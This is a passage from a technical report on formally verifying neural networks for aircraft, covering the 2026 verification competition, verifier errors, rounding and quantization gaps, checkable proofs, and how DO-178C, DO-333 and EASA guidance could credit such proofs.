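Engineers may also get worse results than the ranking suggests, because most teams tune their tools for each benchmark. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting. It reported 544 proofs in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. But it decided 149 of the 150 tasks on malware-detection networks with up to 1.5 million parameters. Even a fairly large network may need no splits if the property holds with a wide margin.

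### Does verification fail beyond a few thousand neurons?

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that the NP-completeness of the problem makes these methods "computationally intractable for networks exceeding a few thousand neurons". Similar statements are common in writing about AI regulation. The competition results contradict the paper's claim, since four tools proved properties of VGG-16, which has about 13.6 million ReLUs.

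A limit of a few thousand neurons is also too high in some cases. The fully connected classifiers in the table have seven layers of 250 neurons, or 1,750 neurons, and no tool decided more than 152 of the 180 tasks. The time limit was only 30 seconds, so the tools would probably decide some of the rest with more time. Still, the number of neurons is no better a guide to what a verifier can handle than the number of parameters.

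Verifiers are more limited in the size of network they can handle when a property covers a large part of the input range. They can handle such properties for ACAS Xu, which has 300 neurons and five inputs. The VGG-16 proofs cover only small changes to individual photographs, and the competition results provide no evidence that a verifier could prove a statement about all the images such a network might receive.

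Levy and Perl recommend RoMA, a statistical method that randomly changes an input many times and estimates the probability of a wrong answer. In a test on the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed by less than 1% from those of a program that computes exact values. The exact program took hours, and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger networks, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes. However, the exact program computed the share of inputs that violate the property being checked. This is harder than checking whether any input violates it, so the time-outs are poor evidence of how large a network ordinary verifiers can handle.

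RoMA also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails. The test doesn't show that the estimates remain accurate for failures as rare as one in a billion per hour, the requirement Levy and Perl cite for flight control. And the method doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which limits its use for weapons.

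The other objection to verifiers, that they need the network's weights, is sound, because a buyer who receives only a sealed program doesn't have them. RoMA only has to run the program. A military customer could avoid the problem by requiring the weights in the contract.

### Object detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes that mark where objects are, each with a label and a confidence score. Aircraft and weapons that search a scene for runways, vehicles or people need detectors, which are harder to verify than classifiers because they have many more outputs and usually take larger images.

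The YOLO benchmark shows what verifiers can do at present. Its network is based on YOLOv2, from a widely used family of object detectors, but most of the original has been replaced by a much smaller network. It divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into 169 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 845 in all. Each box has 25 numbers, so the network has 21,125 outputs. Despite the number of outputs, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the benchmark's 72 properties.

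The property is weak. It requires only that at least one box still identifies the right object with enough confidence after any small change to the image. A detector could meet this requirement and still report several vehicles that don't exist. The proof also covers only the raw outputs, before a program removes duplicate boxes and produces the final list.

A stricter property would constrain the position of the box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the correct box measures 10 by 10 pixels and a verifier proves that no edge of the detector's box can be more than one pixel off. In the worst case, the detector's box shrinks to 8 by 8 pixels, and the IoU is 64/100 = 0.64. The property therefore holds if it requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

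*LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes earlier work that calculates this worst case for detectors that look for a single object. It describes such proofs as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets". Median smoothing, a relative of randomized smoothing, works with full detectors, but it gives only a statistical guarantee about how far the boxes can move and whether the labels can change. The detector in *LipSSD* has parts with a bounded Lipschitz constant, but the paper tests its robustness against attacks without proving it.

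Image size is the clearest gap between these experiments and practical systems. Boeing's taxiing images contain about 27 times as many numbers as the YOLO benchmark's images. The Collins Aerospace network's input contains about 150 times as many as the benchmark's, and would fit a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking such images to the benchmark's width of 52 pixels wouldn't work for aerial surveillance, because a vehicle 20 pixels long would become less than two pixels long and no detector could recognise it.

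### Ways round the limit and what they cost

Certified training makes a network easier to verify, partly because it leaves fewer unstable neurons, but it lowers accuracy, and verification still takes computing time. Kaulen used such training for the six image classifiers whose certified accuracy Ladner and colleagues report, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties. The verifier failed to decide 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 tasks from these networks undecided.

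Training can also limit the Lipschitz constant so that a certificate needs no case splits. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* uses this approach in a program that its developers have proved correct. The program can certify only robustness, and only for fully connected ReLU networks. A property such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is close ahead" would still need a general verifier.

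Abstraction replaces the network with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's. Take an input a between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(a) + ReLU(0.8a)

A verifier can merge the two neurons into 2 · ReLU(a), which is at least as large as the original output for every a in the range. The merged network's output never exceeds 2, so the original's must stay below 2.5. But if the output must stay below 1.9, the merged network violates the requirement at a = 1, where the original gives only 1.8. The verifier then has to undo the merger. With tight requirements, it may have to undo most of its mergers, which wastes the work of building the smaller network.

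Compositional proofs divide the network into parts. The verifier first proves that the output of the first part always lies in some set Z, then that the second part gives an acceptable answer for everything in Z. Each proof involves fewer neurons, but someone has to find a suitable Z. In the toy network that computes the absolute value of x, separate limits on the two hidden neurons were too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The proof succeeds if Z also limits their sum to at most 1. For a network with thousands of neurons at the dividing line, a good Z is hard to find, and proving that the first part's output stays within it may be as hard as proving the original property. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 method of this kind by the developers of NeuralSAT.

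Developers often use a smaller or simpler network, as in several of the competition's benchmarks. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, use an operation that is easier to bound in place of a standard one, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark for a database application uses a single larger network in place of a tree of small ones, because verifiers couldn't handle the switch between them. The proofs apply to the replacement network, so they are useful for a real product only if its manufacturer is willing to install that network.

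A network that takes up less memory isn't always easier to verify. Another benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers in which most weights are either +1 or −1, so they need little storage and could run on a small onboard computer. The version for images of 64 by 64 pixels recognises 96% of German signs, and the one for 30 by 30 pixels, which has only such weights, recognises 82%. Their neurons use a function that jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, and a verifier has to allow for both values when it can't determine whether the input is positive or negative. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, though the tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of them.

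## Verifier errors and differences between the verified network and the installed one

Tools in the 2026 competition gave some wrong answers. An engineer who relies on a proof needs the verifier's "proved" result to be correct and the onboard computer to behave like the network that the verifier analysed.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools had at least one main-track result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

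| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 on others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | generated vehicle images |
| CORA | 1 | logic puzzles |
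| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts combine two faults. A tool gets a penalty if it reports a property as proved and another tool presents a valid counterexample, or if it reports a violation without a valid counterexample of its own. For safety, only false proofs matter. Agate's total is a poor measure of its false proofs because a last-minute bug in the program made its counterexamples invalid. It collected 661 penalties on sentence classification, where 662 properties are false. The published tables don't separate the two faults for NeuralSAT and nnenum, so their totals of 94 and 58 are upper limits on the false proofs that the competition detected.

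One error cancels fifteen correct answers, so NeuralSAT scored zero on the sentence benchmark even though it decided 963 of the 1,080 tasks correctly. That zero kept it out of third place.

The organisers also tightened the rules for borderline cases. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a limit by a small tolerance, so one tool could earn points for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet its limits exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output missed its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points but no other tool lost any. Suppose a violation requires an output of at least 1 and the reference run gives 0.99995. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its numbers, so the exact output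 could be slightly above or below 1, and the run can't be used to determine which tool is right.

A verifier can receive few or no penalties even if its methods don't guarantee that its "proved" answers are correct. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports "proved" if they stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It received credit for 204 of them and was penalised twice in total. NNV and n2v had no penalties, but both include a statistical method for large networks, and a "proved" answer from that method is correct only with some probability.

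The vision transformer results are the most doubtful. ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. *SoundnessBench* reports that Marabou's 100% result on a benchmark of this kind in 2023 later turned out to be unsound. ACT's other results don't suggest that it is unusually strong. For example, it proved 2 properties of the fully connected image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved 25. ACT checks its computed bounds by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether the results lie within them, but this could easily miss a small error. Its 77 additional proofs may be correct, but they need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

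### Benchmarks with known answers

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on properties that its designers know to be false. The original version has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The designers kept only counterexamples that strong search methods failed to find, because a verifier that finds one at the start never runs the code that produces proofs.

The designers tested four verifiers, with 100 seconds per task. In their worst settings, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported 10 of the 206 false properties as proved, and the 2023 version of Marabou reported 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, although neither could process the vision transformers.

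The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from an error in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. The error affected average-pooling layers, which slide a window over an image and output the average at each position. The library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. The developers have since corrected the error. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, but its developers suspect its connection to the optimiser Gurobi.

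A second verifier therefore helps only if it doesn't share the relevant code with the first. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all build on the same library, and an engineer who checked α,β-CROWN against NeuralSAT on these networks would have gotten the same false result from both.

The 2026 competition used a version of SoundnessBench that the α,β-CROWN team had proposed, with two networks and 60 tasks. Their tool found counterexamples in 45 tasks, Vibecheck in 39 and PyRAT in 7. These numbers mostly measure how well the tools search for counterexamples, because a task did not test a tool's method of proof if the tool found the counterexample.

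Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, translates logic puzzles into networks using the link from the proof of NP-completeness. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the right answer is known for all 100 networks. But these networks have a single hidden layer and no pooling, so they couldn't have revealed the bug in auto_LiRPA.

### Proofs that a small program can check

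Testing can find bugs in a verifier but can't show that it has none. Proving the verifier itself correct is usually impractical because it is a large program written for speed. Instead, the verifier can output a proof of each result for a much simpler program to check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

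Their example has two inputs and two neurons in a row:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁)

b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = ReLU(b₂)

The output is f₂. With x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, the verifier must show that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each case ends in a contradiction:

- If the first neuron is inactive, b₁ is at most 0. But b₁ = x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, f₂ is 0. But a counterexample needs an f₂ of at least 0.25.
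- If both are active, b₂ is at least 0. But b₂ = −2f₁ = −2b₁ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

The proof records the tree of cases and, where a contradiction needs several equations, the factors to multiply them by before adding them. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such factors exist whenever the conditions in a case contradict each other. The checker confirms that the cases cover all possibilities, then multiplies, adds and compares, with no need to search.

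Verifiers also avoid splits by deriving new limits, which the proof must justify too. In the example, f₁ can't be negative, so b₂ = −2f₁ is at most 0 and f₂ must be 0. This contradicts the required 0.25, so no splits are needed. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), a proof records such a step by giving the limit on the neuron's input, the factors that establish it, and the resulting limit on the neuron's output.

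Isac and colleagues obtained proofs in almost all cases on the ACAS Xu networks. Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them usually took considerably less time than the original verification. Proof size is a bigger obstacle than time. As *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains, it depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A GPU verifier that works through half a million cases for one property would have to record a justification for each.

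The proof checker must also be correct. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors like the verifier it checks. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker that uses exact arithmetic and whose core is formally proved correct. This checker accepted Marabou's proofs for all 90 queries about a network that steers a small wheeled robot. But according to *PICID* (2025), it was the only formally verified checker for such proofs, and it lacks basic optimisations, which restricts it to small networks. PICID instead translates the proofs into Alethe, a format that general logic solvers already use, so engineers can apply existing checkers.

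The competition doesn't yet require checkable proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

A checked proof applies only to the equations the verifier generated from the network. If the verifier encodes a pooling layer incorrectly, the checker will accept a valid proof about a different network.

### From training file to aircraft computer

A network goes through several programs between training and flight, and each can change its behaviour.

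| Step | What happens | Same function in exact arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Export | a program writes the network to an exchange file, often in the ONNX format | yes, if every program interprets the layers alike |
| Operator fusion | an optimiser merges neighbouring operations into one | yes |
| Quantization | a converter replaces precise numbers with coarser ones | no |
| Compilation | a compiler produces machine instructions and may reorder calculations | yes |
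| Execution | the hardware rounds intermediate results | no |

Fusion often removes a normalisation layer, which subtracts a constant m from each neuron's value and divides the result by a constant s. The original network computes (wx + b − m)/s. The optimiser replaces the weight w with w/s and the bias b with (b − m)/s before flight, so the installed network computes (w/s)x + (b − m)/s. The two formulas are algebraically equal, but the computer rounds at different points.

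Quantization changes the network much more. Suppose a network's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the converter stores them as whole multiples of 1/127, which fit into 8 bits. Each weight can then be off by about 0.004. A neuron's weighted sum of 50 inputs between 0 and 1 can be off by up to 50 · 0.004 = 0.2, although the errors usually cancel in part. If the verifier proved a property of the original network with a margin of 0.05, that proof doesn't establish the property for the installed network.

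The type of hardware can also affect the network's outputs. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors and may combine their partial sums in a different order on each run. Engineers configure the circuits of an FPGA chip for one task and choose how many bits each intermediate result gets. If they choose too few, a sum can overflow. For example, in signed 8-bit arithmetic that wraps around, 100 + 100 gives −56.

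Hardware can also change the weights after installation. Cosmic radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory, and flipping the highest exponent bit of the 32-bit number 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If a weight is stored as an 8-bit integer, a flipped bit changes it by at most 128 steps. The 2026 version of NNV can analyse networks whose weights vary within limits, but it could prove almost nothing if the limits were wide enough to include the flipped 32-bit weight. Error-correcting memory and regular checks of the weights against a stored checksum are better protection.

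### Why a correct proof can fail on a computer

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers of this type are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, the terms sum to 1 in any order. The statement "the result is at least 0.5" is therefore true of the exact sum but false for a program that adds the terms in the first order.

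Well-trained networks seldom contain numbers this large. Typical rounding errors are tiny, but they matter when two scores are almost equal or an output is very close to its limit. A verifier searches for exactly such inputs, because a proof must hold for the worst input in the set.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) studied existing image classifiers that a complete verifier had reported robust around certain images. They found inputs within the permitted range that the running networks misclassified. Because the verifier did not treat rounding exactly, its result that no counterexample existed was false for the program that ran. Such inputs are very close to the boundary between two answers, so this finding doesn't mean that verified networks often fail in ordinary use.

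More careful rounding in the verifier solves only part of the problem. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its bounds always contain the exact result. For the sum above, it might correctly compute 1 as both bounds, but the installed program can still output 0. In their 2025 work on deployed networks, Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed network can output, including when the order of operations varies. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

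The demonstrations use networks built for the purpose, so they show that failures are possible but not how common they are. The possibility alone may matter to a military buyer, because a buyer that doesn't fully trust a network's supplier can't assume that rounding errors are accidental.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy is to prove each property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error. For a sum of n numbers, in whatever order the computer adds them, the error is at most about

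(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000006. With 50 terms no larger than 1, the error is at most 0.00015, so a margin of 0.01 would be ample for this one sum. A full calculation must also carry the errors through later layers, which can amplify them. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.0005 and the same limit is 1.2, more than any single term. The method therefore works well for small networks at high precision and poorly at the low precision that saves memory and power.

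Careful rounding also makes verifiers slower. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for calculations on CPUs, but the tool uses GPUs for large networks. α,β-CROWN can calculate with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers reduces rounding errors but doesn't guarantee that the computed bounds account for them.

Verifying the quantized network removes the largest discrepancy. If all sums use integers and none overflows, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. For example, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ equals 1 in 32-bit integer arithmetic, however the compiler orders the operations. The verifier must still model how the program rounds when it rescales a result for the next layer.

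This rounding turns the smooth pieces of a network into step functions, which are harder to analyse. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proved that exact verification of quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder in the worst case than verification of the idealised networks. Its techniques were up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods, but progress remains limited. The traffic-sign networks for which no tool found a proof in the 2026 competition use an extreme form of quantization.

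### Verifying or generating the installed code

Engineers can also verify the network's C code with general software verifiers. These model each operation as the computer performs it and can find errors that a network verifier would not detect, such as a loop that reads past the end of an array of weights.

*NeuroCodeBench* (2023), by Manino, Menezes and colleagues, tests how well this works on 32 networks written in plain C, with 607 safety properties. Leading software verifiers struggled to give correct answers because they only partly supported the standard C mathematics library and the larger networks were too complex for them. A software verifier has to work out the network's structure from loops and array accesses, while a tool like α,β-CROWN receives the structure directly and has fast methods for analysing it. Code-level proofs are therefore realistic at present for individual functions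 and small networks, but not for a camera network with millions of weights. They also cover only the C code, so they would not detect an error introduced by the compiler.

Another approach is to keep the translation simple enough for engineers to follow. *ACETONE* (2022), by De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, presents a program that turns a trained feedforward network into C code for safety-critical systems. The code preserves the meaning of the original network, and engineers can trace it back to the network's description. Before flight, they can also calculate an upper limit on its running time, to check that outputs such as collision warnings will arrive soon enough to be useful. Calculating this limit is very difficult for most GPU software.

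Traceable code fixes the order of operations, so a verifier can model one calculation instead of every order that a GPU might use. The program still rounds, however, so traceability doesn't make a real-number proof valid. The main drawback is speed, since simple code on an ordinary processor doesn't use the parallel hardware that makes large image networks practical. The code generator also needs assurance, through formal tool qualification or a separate check of its output.

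If the inputs form a small finite set, as in the DLR safety nets, engineers can avoid most of these problems by testing the installed program on every input. At a millisecond per run, the flight computer could process every grid point for HCAS in about 36 minutes and for VCAS in about ten hours. This tests the exported, quantized and compiled network together, provided that the computer always gives the same output for the same input. A camera image has far too many possible values to test this way.

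## Credit for proofs under avionics software standards

A proof about the installed network helps a manufacturer get approval only if the authority gives it certification credit, which means accepting the proof as meeting an objective of the relevant standard. For airborne software, that standard is DO-178C, which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe developed together. Both the FAA and EASA accept it.

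### What DO-178C requires at each level

Engineers first assess the worst effect a software failure could have. The severity of that effect sets the development assurance level (DAL), which determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition, showing that it can change its decision by itself |
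| B | hazardous | 69 | every outcome of every decision |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | no structural coverage required |
| E | none | 0 | – |

Developers start from high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code without further information. A compiler then produces the object code that runs on the aircraft. At levels A to C, developers have to check each step and trace it in both directions. They write tests from the requirements, for normal and abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code those tests run.

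At DAL D, developers test against the high-level requirements, but they don't have to test against the low-level ones or measure structural coverage. Most of the objectives that cause trouble for neural networks therefore apply only from DAL C upwards.

### Objectives that a trained network can't meet as written

A network can have high-level requirements and pass tests against them, but low-level requirements are a problem. A developer could declare the layers and weights to be the low-level requirements, and a programmer could write code from them, but nobody could trace any individual weight to a high-level requirement. If the developer leaves the weights out, the software contains thousands of numbers that no requirement covers. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace,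 attributes the problem to the fact that the network's behaviour comes from training data instead of written "shall" statements.

Structural coverage has the opposite problem, because a network meets the objective too easily. The code for an ACAS Xu prototype network can consist of a few loops that multiply and add, plus one decision that checks whether a neuron's sum is positive. A single run makes this decision 300 times. If at least one neuron is active and at least one is inactive, both outcomes occur. Because the decision has only one condition, the run then satisfies even the DAL A criterion. With random weights, the same test would almost certainly still reach 100% coverage, although the network's advice would be nonsense.

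### When a proof may replace a test

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C from 2011, lets developers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and of some tests that compare the code with its requirements. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on the A380. A developer who wants credit for a proof has to meet several conditions:

- The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning.
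- The method must be sound, and the developer must justify that it is.
- The developer must state and justify every assumption, for example about the computer or the range of the input data.
- If the proof concerns source code or a model, the developer must show that the property still holds for the object code.
- If proofs replace the tests that would have produced structural coverage, the developer must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extraneous.

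Developers must still run some tests on the target computer, because a proof can't show that the hardware matches its description. DO-333 is six years older than Reluplex and deals with conventional software, but it doesn't exclude neural networks, so a developer could try to meet its conditions with a network verifier.

The condition on notation is the easiest to meet, because a network is a formula and VNN-LIB 2.0 gives properties an exact meaning. The developer would also have to show that the verifier and the code generator interpret every layer in the exchange file in the same way.

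Soundness is harder to establish. Published theorems show that methods such as Reluplex and β-CROWN are sound in exact arithmetic, but the developer would have to extend the proofs to cover rounding in the verifier. Statistical certificates, such as those from randomized smoothing, can't meet the soundness condition and are more like test evidence than proofs.

The requirement to justify assumptions excludes most proofs about networks that process camera images. In the taxiing studies, a developer would have to justify the assumption that the generator can produce every image the real camera will capture, and nobody has done that.

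For conventional code, showing that a property holds for the object code mainly means checking what the compiler did. If the network is also quantized, the developer must either verify the quantized version or prove the property with a sufficient margin, which is realistic for a small network with a few measured inputs.

Completeness is the most demanding condition, because the requirements must specify an output for every possible input. The ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues proved do not meet it, since they cover less than 0.1% of any network's input range. Robustness certificates do not meet it either, because they cover only inputs close to particular images. A requirement that a network always give the same advice as its table would meet it. A proof of one property could therefore replace the tests for one requirement, but it would not rule out unintended behaviour.

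### Qualifying the verifier

A developer who relies on a tool's output without checking it must usually qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330. DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, which is roughly as demanding as DAL A, down to TQL-5. A code generator for DAL A software needs TQL-1 because it can put an error into the aircraft. A verifier, which can only fail to detect an error, needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 at DAL A and B if the developer also uses its results to drop other verification work.

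At TQL-5, the developer mostly tests whether the tool does what its users need, without examining how its makers wrote it. This is weak protection against errors like the pooling-layer bug in auto_LiRPA, which tests would have missed if they included no pooling layers.

If a small program checks every proof the verifier produces, the developer can qualify that program instead of the verifier. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to tools that themselves use AI. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, it writes that such tools may need no qualification if someone verifies their outputs fully and independently.

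### EASA's objectives for learning assurance

EASA has gone furthest in writing requirements for machine learning. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. EASA calls the paper's objectives usable but not definitive guidance. It can apply them to a project through a Certification Review Item, which records how an applicant will show compliance, and it already applies the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

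Learning assurance adds evidence about data and training to the usual evidence about software. Several of its objectives concern the trained model's behaviour, and the applicant must meet similar objectives for the version installed on the aircraft. EASA uses "stability" for something close to what verifier researchers call local robustness, and "robustness" for behaviour in adverse conditions, including inputs outside the operational design domain. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a general standard on formal methods for neural networks, also uses "stability".

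EASA wants evidence of stability across the whole operational design domain. No finite set of tests can provide this for continuous inputs, so proofs have an obvious role. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA names formal methods as a promising way to show robustness. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but recommended no particular tools. Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that EASA sets objectives but does not yet have guidelines on the tools and methods for achieving them.

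Objective LM-04 asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data. A standard formula from learning theory is

gap ≤ √((b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where b is the number of bits that store the weights, n the number of training examples (assumed to be a random sample) and δ the probability that the limit fails. Each HCAS network in the DLR safety net has about 21,000 weights and biases of 32 bits and 53,792 training points. The formula gives a gap of more than 200 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Better formulas exist, but EASA itself acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks. A separate test set gives a much tighter figure. With 10,000 random test examples, the measured error rate is at most about 1.9 percentage points too low, at 99.9% confidence. That figure holds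 only if flights resemble the test data.

EASA published a proposed Issue 3 on June 3, 2026, and the consultation closed on August 12. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. Christensen and colleagues find that the objective of verifying a model against its requirements carries over almost word for word. They find that the generalization objective splits into a limit calculated in advance and a check afterwards.

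EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, names Issue 2 as its basis. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

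### ED-324 and the FAA's case-by-case approach

EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. It is meant to sit between the system-level standards and DO-178C, and it would end with a check that the implemented network performs like the trained one. EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment in August 2025, when the committee was already working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot. Publication was then due in June 2026, but the standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, now lists a target of December 31, 2026.

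The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's new standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to DAL C. Their presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes controls on data, requirements and development, and treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at agreed thresholds, but doesn't mention formal methods. DO-333 might still apply to the software that implements the network, because the new standard leaves DO-178C and its supplements in place.

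The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. The guiding principles in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* include working within existing processes, starting with less critical functions, and treating networks that are fixed before flight separately from those that keep learning. Applicants agree on their evidence with the FAA in an "issue paper". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has approved an issue paper for a DAL D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

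In meetings with industry since then, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements: the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and the completeness of its data. A verifier could provide direct evidence of sensitivity, by proving a bound on how much a small input change alters the output, and of behaviour, by proving that the model behaves as required within a stated set of inputs. The other four depend on data and statistics.

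### Permitted, expected and credited

A method is permitted if applicants may use it, expected if the authority will ask for it, and credited once the authority has accepted a particular result as meeting an objective. Claims that regulators "accept" formal verification often conflate the three.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Position of proofs about networks |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333 | established supplement | permitted if the developer meets its conditions |
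| EASA Issue 2 | guidance, applied project by project | permitted; EASA expects evidence of stability and robustness, by any suitable method |
| EASA Issue 3 and first AI rules | proposals | no credit before EASA adopts or applies them |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | draft | absent from the committee's 2025 presentation |
| FAA roadmap | in use, project by project | open to agreement in an issue paper |

Bezzecchi and colleagues say that authorities are exploring formal analysis of networks, but mention no case in which either authority has credited such a proof. The verification evidence they list for the cruising-altitude network consists of test results.

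### The safety net, objective by objective

Christensen and colleagues list eleven objectives from Issue 2 that their safety nets fulfil or partly address. The safety nets do so because a computer has compared the network with the table at every grid point and stored every difference.

| Objective | The applicant must show | What the check of every grid point provides |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | a limit on generalization error, confirmed with test data | zero error on the grid |
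| LM-09 | performance on the test data | an exact figure, from the same data as in training |
| LM-10 | that the model meets its requirements | agreement with the table at every grid point |
| LM-12 | stability across the operational design domain | correct advice at each point, but no limit on changes between points |
| LM-13 | robustness in adverse conditions | detection of values outside the permitted range |
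| LM-16 | that verification is complete | an exact count of the inputs |
| IMP-09 to IMP-12 | stability, robustness, requirements and completeness for the installed model | the same, if the check runs on the installed model |

The case for credit is strongest for LM-10, because the table is the requirement and the check covers every permitted input. DO-178C also recognises exhaustive input testing as an alternative method for simple, isolated software, so a developer might get credit for the check without calling it a proof.

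Using the same data for training and testing is defensible here, although it breaks a basic rule of machine learning. The rule exists because a network may do worse on inputs it hasn't seen, and the safety net has no unseen inputs. An authority would still have to agree to the exception.

The claim about stability is weaker. HCAS rounds directions to steps of 9 degrees, so a measured direction of 4.4 degrees becomes 0 and one of 4.6 becomes 9. This 0.2-degree difference in measurement changes the network's input by 9 degrees and can alter the advice. Correct answers at both points don't show that such a jump is acceptable. A range check can detect an impossible distance, but not a wrong but plausible one from a faulty sensor.

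The four IMP objectives require the check to cover the program that runs on the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues trained and timed their safety nets on a workstation with an RTX 4090 graphics card. Different rounding on the flight computer could create an error that isn't in the stored list, so the developer would have to repeat the check on that computer.

The proposed Issue 3 could make the argument harder. It splits the generalization objective into a requirement for a limit in advance and a new requirement for verification afterwards. Christensen and colleagues welcome the split because their check meets the requirement for verification. But the check doesn't supply a limit in advance, and they concede that statistical limits are still too loose for large networks to meet that requirement.

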